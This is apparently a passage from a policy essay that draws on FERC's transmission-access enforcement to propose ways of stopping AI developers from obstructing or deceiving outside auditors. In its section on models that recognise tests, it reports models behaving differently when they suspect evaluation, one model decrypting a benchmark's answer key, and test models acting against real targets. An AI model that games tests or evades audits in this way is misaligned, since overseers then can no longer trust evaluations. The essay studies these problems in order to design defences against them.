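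## Detecting unequal treatment and enforcing the rule

Order No. 888 left a utility's network staff and sales staff in the same company and relied on rules to keep them apart. By the end of 1999, FERC had concluded that this was not enough. A utility that could no longer openly refuse a competitor could still turn it away for a technical reason that no outsider could check. An AI developer could do the same to an auditor, and the auditor would find this harder to detect than a power marketer would.

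### How utilities still favoured themselves

Many complaints were about spare capacity, which each line's owner calculated for itself. A FERC reform proposal (1999) describes three cases in which the agency had found violations. Washington Water Power told the market that it had no firm capacity, then offered its own marketing affiliate an "interruptible firm" service that no competitor could buy. Wisconsin Power & Light refused a customer, saying its lines were full, but FERC found that it had favoured its own sales staff and changed its capacity figures without posting the changes. Illinois Power admitted posting a wrong figure.

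In Order No. 2000, FERC (1999) also recorded complaints that it had not ruled on. On 21 July 1999 Clarksdale, a Mississippi city, tried to buy 20 megawatts from a nearby cooperative. Entergy, which owned the lines, refused to carry the power, saying the route had no capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day the posted capacity was 1,700 megawatts. By then the cooperative had sold the power to someone else. In another complaint, American Electric Power cut an Indiana agency's delivery and told the agency seven minutes later. The agency had no time to find a replacement at the market price of $35 a megawatt-hour, so it bought emergency power from American Electric Power at $100.

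Such incidents can happen without bad intent. The spare capacity on one utility's lines depends on how much power its neighbours are sending, so an honest estimate can be badly wrong. FERC conceded that it might be impossible to tell an honest error from a self-serving one, and the utilities stressed this difficulty. Their trade association blamed scarce lines and immature technology, and Duke dismissed the evidence as anecdotal. Entergy pointed out that the people complaining were its competitors, and argued that investors would be unlikely to propose 20,000 megawatts of new plants in its region, as they were doing, if they expected unfair treatment.

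Without accusing particular companies of bad faith, FERC relied on formal orders that raised serious concerns about at least four utilities, on breaches its staff had confirmed, and on customers' continuing reluctance to complain, which probably left other cases unreported. FERC also argued that suspicion alone was harmful, because companies that distrusted the grid's owner would build fewer plants and withhold operating data that kept the system stable.

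Moot accepts that some discrimination remained but doubts that anyone knew how much, since no empirical study existed. Moot argues that many disputes arose because FERC had never prescribed a way to calculate capacity. Entergy changed its method twice in a few years, and each change started new arguments over which method was right. Moot had represented Entergy in some of these disputes, but the diagnosis was good, and FERC's next reform largely followed it.

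### Independent operators and a common formula

Order No. 2000 encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to regional transmission organisations, independent bodies that each run the grid across several owners' territories. The utilities still own the lines and receive the income from them. The regional organisation calculates capacity, decides on requests to use the lines and manages congestion, and it has no power plants to favour.

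FERC also had an engineering reason for this. The American grid is made up of three interconnected systems that each behave like a single machine, yet more than 100 owners were running it in about 140 separately controlled areas. A regional operator could see power flows that no owner could see alone.

Joining a regional organisation was voluntary. By 2005, Moot reports, these organisations had formed in much of the country but not in the Southeast, the Northwest or the Southwest. There is some evidence that they helped where they did form. Mansur and White (2012), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, studied a large eastern region that moved from private deals to a centrally run market, and found efficiency gains far above the cost of the change. They attribute the gains to better information about congestion, so their result doesn't show how much discrimination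 the change ended. Duke pointed out in 1999 that disputes over the tariff continued in California, New England and the mid-Atlantic after independent operators took over, although those operators had no electricity of their own to sell.

Order No. 890 of 2007 required owners in regions that kept functional unbundling to develop consistent methods of calculating capacity and publish them. FERC called the calculation one of the "most critical functions" under the tariff. Two utilities, E.ON U.S. and Southern, objected that FERC had again found no actual discrimination. Southern added that an owner earns more by granting requests than by refusing them. In Order No. 890-A, FERC replied that the law let it act against opportunities to discriminate, and that an owner's income from network service usually does not rise when a customer adds a supplier. It also argued that clearer rules would protect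 honest owners from accusations.

The case for independent operators is stronger than the case for a common formula, because independent operators remove the motive to discriminate and their gains have been measured. FERC did not measure discrimination before and after Order No. 890, so the case for a common formula rests mostly on logic. An outsider who knows how the figure should be calculated can check whether the owner did it correctly.

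### Audits and penalties

In 2005 Congress gave FERC much wider power to impose fines, and large penalties soon followed. FERC's *Enforcement Civil Penalty Actions* lists a $10 million penalty against PacifiCorp in January 2007 for self-reported breaches of the tariff and the standards of conduct. On the same day, FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2007) settled allegations that a subsidiary of SCANA, a South Carolina energy company, had misused network service. SCANA paid a $9 million penalty and gave up $1.8 million in profits and transmission revenue.

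If SCANA gained only that $1.8 million, the settlement cost it six times its gain. A company considering the same conduct would lose money on average only if its chance of being caught were above one in six. Smaller cases probably deter less. In 2011, FERC fined Black Hills Power $200,000 for failings that included not posting required information and serving an affiliate without telling other customers.

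Audits regularly find faults. In fiscal 2025 FERC completed 10 audits with 63 findings of non-compliance, opened 24 investigations and approved 11 settlements worth $36.57 million. These figures also cover gas, accounting, market manipulation and reliability, so they are a poor measure of how often owners discriminate. Moot interpreted the audits of the early 2000s as showing errors and poor postings but no sign of rampant discrimination, though auditors may find only the faults that leave records. Moot also warned, more convincingly, that heavier fines do little good if the company can't tell what the rule requires, so a definition of the service has to come before the penalties.

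### A public log of requests

FERC's rules for the public information system that Order No. 889 created have become much more detailed since 1996. The current text of *Open Access Same-Time Information Systems* (1996), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires an owner to post nearly every request before answering it. The entry shows the time of the request, its place in the queue and the result. An owner that refuses a request must give its reason and keep the supporting evidence for five years. If a busy route shows no long-term capacity for six months, the owner must explain why.

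The most useful part for AI is the comparison between how the owner treats its affiliates and how it treats everyone else. Each month the owner posts how many requests it received and refused, counting its affiliates' requests separately. Each quarter it posts the average time its studies took, split the same way. An owner that is persistently late with outsiders' studies must also publish how many employees it has assigned to the work.

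An AI developer could keep the same kind of log. Suppose the log for one quarter shows the following for requests to use a helpful-only version.

| | Developer's safety staff | Outside auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 | 20 |
| Refused | 1 (2%) | 6 (30%) |
| Average days until access worked | 1 | 12 |
| Requests cut short for lack of capacity | 0 | 5 |

These numbers don't prove unequal treatment, because outsiders may have needed background checks or asked for versions that no longer existed. But the regulator can use them to decide where to look, even if no auditor has complained.

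The log would need two changes for AI. A public entry could reveal an unreleased model or an auditor's line of inquiry, so the developer should publish totals and send the full entries to the regulator. The developer should also have to record staff access automatically, because an employee who opens a model from a laptop does not file a request, and the log would otherwise have no staff entries in its left-hand column.

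### When the model recognises a test

The log records whether an auditor got access, but not what the auditor got access to. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

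An AI model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models are probably better at recognising tests.

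There is also evidence that models not only spot tests when asked but behave differently when they suspect one. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from its automated behavioural tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. They also found that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, and could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

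By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to spoil audits. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic then reported that the same model had guessed it was being tested on two of the 1,266 difficult web searches in the BrowseComp benchmark, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key. The Transluce experiment of August 2026 is more reassuring, since it found that who appeared to be asking had only small effects on average.

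A comparability rule cannot solve this, because a model that recognises outsiders' tests will recognise the developer's own tests too. The developer treats auditors unequally if it makes their work easier to recognise, for instance by labelling their accounts in text the model can read, or if it trains the model on copies of their tasks. The rule should forbid both. It should also let auditors mix their tests with realistic work and examine the internal signals that Anthropic's researchers suppressed.

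### Checking which model answers

A developer can also give an evaluator a different model from the one it releases to the public. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second, and the version Meta had released to the public later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

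Outsiders could resolve that because Meta published the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin also relied on published weights in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts several times to an endpoint and to a copy known to be genuine, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77 per cent of the time. Of 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

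Resellers of closed models can be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them closely. Nearly 46 per cent of the identity checks failed. These sellers substitute a cheaper model to save money, whereas a developer's motive would be to pass an audit.

With a closed model, the auditor has no copy known to be genuine to test against. It can only compare responses from two sources, such as its own endpoint and the public one, or from its own endpoint on different days. Suppose the public endpoint serves a model that completes 60 per cent of a set of tasks, while the auditor's serves a weaker one that completes 50 per cent. With about 380 attempts on each endpoint, the auditor would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. If the developer sent just one in ten of the auditor's requests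 to the weaker model, the gap would shrink to one percentage point, and the auditor would need about 38,000 attempts on each endpoint.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) similarly found that tests based on text alone struggle to detect compressed versions of a model and random substitution. Log-probabilities help, but a dishonest developer could falsify those too. This is consistent with the result from Goyal and colleagues' probe, which did no better than guessing when given only predictions.

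Hardware offers stronger proof. Some AI chips have a secure mode that measures the software and data loaded onto them, and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. A check would take three steps:

1. Before the audit, the developer gives the regulator a code computed from the weights it intends to release.
2. The chips that serve the auditor produce a signed statement of what they have loaded.
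3. The auditor's software verifies the signature and compares the codes before it sends any questions.

A 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips found that secure mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent. The models tested were much smaller than today's frontier models, so a developer running one model across many chips might see a larger slowdown. The statement of what is running also covers only the components it measures. If it left out the classifiers, standing instructions and routing software, a developer could load the right weights and still send difficult questions elsewhere. The auditor must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

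Slow service is easier to catch. The auditor's software can record how long each answer takes and how often a request fails, and the regulator can compare those figures with the same figures for the staff. Regulators could also borrow a method from fair-housing enforcement, in which matched pairs of testers who differ only in race ask about the same flat. Testers here would send the same questions from an auditor's account and an ordinary account in the same hour.

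### Deadlines, an ombudsman and fines

A deadline keeps a developer from refusing a request by ignoring it. A rule might give the developer five business days to answer a licensed auditor, after which the law treats the request as approved. This works well for an account or a document, but if the auditor needs a special version of a model, an engineer still has to prepare it. For those requests, fines should start once the request is approved, and the bar on releasing an unaudited model should stay in force. Automatic approval should also apply only to auditors whose testing environment has already passed inspection, because otherwise a missed email could put an unguarded model on an insecure network.

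An ombudsman, an official who settles complaints informally, costs less than a tribunal and may hear from people who would never sue. FERC's enforcement hotline plays a similar role and resolved 307 calls in fiscal 2025. In the late 1990s its staff confirmed some capacity errors that callers reported, and the utilities corrected most of them within several months. That would be too slow for an auditor with 20 business days, who needs an answer within about two days. Confidentiality is also harder to provide than on the grid, because if only three auditors are testing a model, the developer can guess which one complained. The ombudsman should therefore run random checks too, so that a visit doesn't reveal a complaint.

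The size of a fine depends on how likely the regulator is to discover a violation. If G is what the developer gains by cheating and p is the chance that it gets caught, the fine F deters a company that cares only about money when

F > G / p

Suppose that weakening an audit lets a developer release its model 30 days earlier, which is worth $100 million, and that the regulator would discover this one time in five. The fine must exceed $500 million to deter the developer. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for those 30 days is $30 million, which would deter only a gain of less than $6 million. The EU's €600 million fine in the earlier example would be enough. Increasing the chance of detection is often easier than increasing the fine, so spending on logs and signed statements lets a legislature set smaller fines.

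I would put the log first because the other tools depend on it, and the deadline second because it protects an auditor while the audit is still running. An ombudsman, who can handle honest confusion, would come third. Fines would come last because, although they are necessary against deliberate cheating, they arrive long after the model's release.

### A neutral operator for models

FERC's best remedy was to take control of the network away from its owner. For AI, a neutral operator could hold copies of each developer's models and run them for auditors and researchers. The developer would no longer know who was testing what, and could not slow the service or swap the model after handing it over.

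The computing power would be affordable. On the earlier assumption of 64 chips at $3 per chip per hour, keeping one version available all year would cost about $1.7 million. Three versions from each of six developers would cost about $30 million.

The handover is the hard part. A utility that joins a regional organisation still owns and maintains its lines. The operator sends instructions, and would keep none of the equipment if it lost the job. An operator that runs a model needs the weights, and could keep a copy. It also needs the developer's serving software, which may be a trade secret, and a new delivery each time the developer changes something. A store of six companies' best models would be the industry's most attractive target for thieves.

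The engineering argument for regional operators does not apply to AI either. Power on one utility's lines affects its neighbours within moments, so a single operator makes the whole grid work better, but running Claude and GPT in the same building does not improve either model.

A more modest design keeps the weights on the developer's servers and gives the operator control over access. The operator would issue accounts, manage the queue, keep the log and check the chips' signed statements. FERC approved a similar arrangement for electricity in 2005. Under Entergy's plan, an Independent Coordinator of Transmission would grant or deny requests while Entergy still owned and ran the grid. In an AI version, the developer would no longer decide who gets access and when. It could still tamper with the service, so the hardware checks would matter more than under full custody.

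A government body could be the operator, since it can handle classified threats and does not need developers' fees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute already test unreleased models. But Hatheway notes that the US centre concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and cites a report that the administration had sidelined it. An auditor studying a different harm, or a government's own use of a model, might wait a long time for an account. The UK institute has no authority over American developers, and in its July tests two models acted against real targets, which shows that a government laboratory can also lose control of a model.

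A private non-profit body would be less exposed to changes of government. Most regional grid operators take this form, with FERC approving their rules and users paying their costs. Hatheway proposes a related network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with stable funding kept apart from commercial pressure. The developers, as the largest and best-informed members, could come to run the body. To guard against this, the body's charter could bar them from choosing the board and require a compulsory levy to fund its work.

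For most audits, a private operator that controls access under a regulator's supervision looks like the better choice. The government institutes would keep the tests that need classified information. Full custody could be reserved for a developer that has already cheated. FERC started with the less intrusive remedy and threatened a stronger one, but never made membership of a regional organisation compulsory. A statute that names the stronger remedy and the violation that triggers it would make the threat more believable.

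### Signs that a developer is evading the rule

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Two or three at once would justify an inspection.

- Capacity appears soon after an auditor complains that there is none.
- Staff wait a day for a kind of access that takes outsiders weeks.
- The developer refuses requests on security grounds but cites no published condition.
- Answers or speeds change during an audit, and the developer has announced no update.
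- The model behaves better for the auditor than for ordinary accounts with the same questions.
- The signed statement from the chips is missing, or leaves out the software that routes requests.
- The final version reaches the auditor only days before release.
- The developer moves its own testing to a team or model name that the rule does not cover.
- Refusals rise while complaints fall to nothing.
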